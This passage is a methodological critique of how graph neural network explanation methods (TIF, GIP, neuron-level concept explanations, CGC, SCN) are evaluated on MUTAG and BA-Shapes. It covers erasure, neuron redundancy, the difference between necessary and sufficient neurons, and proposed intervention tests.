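Yang and colleagues measure explanation accuracy by giving TIF's explanation to a separately trained GNN and recording that GNN's confidence in its prediction. On MUTAG, TIF scored 88.2% and GIP 90.1%. This measure shows whether the explanation contains evidence that another network can use, not whether TIF itself relied on it. A network whose explanation showed a nitro group would score well even if it based its own prediction on something else. To measure stability, they also gave TIF the same graph repeatedly and recorded how often it chose the same path.

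Xuanyuan and colleagues intervened on trained networks by erasure, which sets a neuron's values to zero. They judged it a poor measure of importance because the networks contained many redundant neurons. The MUTAG network had at least three neurons for the nitro group. Suppose three such neurons each add 1 to the score for "mutagenic" and the threshold is 0.5. Removing one leaves a score of 2, so the prediction stands, but removing all three would reverse it. Erasing all the neurons that match the same formula would be a fairer test of the concept.

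Instead of erasure, they used two measures that leave the network unchanged: how much a neuron's contributions vary across the class scores, and how strongly its activity correlates with the network's loss. They explained single predictions separately, by adapting GNNExplainer's approach to learn a mask over the neurons. In the appendix, they describe the goal as finding necessary neurons, whose removal would change the prediction, but the formula they derive favors sufficient neurons, which are enough to preserve it. The difference matters with three nitro neurons, since any one of them may be sufficient while none is necessary.

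A researcher could test CGC on the bottom node of the house in BA-Shapes by replacing the concept vector of its base-graph neighbour with that of another node with the same code. If the code describes what the network uses, the prediction should stay the same. A vector from a different concept should have a larger effect, at least for nodes where the explanation gives that neighbour a high weight. For SCN, the researcher could recolour a green house blue and record the subgraph's concept, its score and the prediction. If the score jumped while the concept's code stayed the same, the explanation would be missing the step that decided the label.
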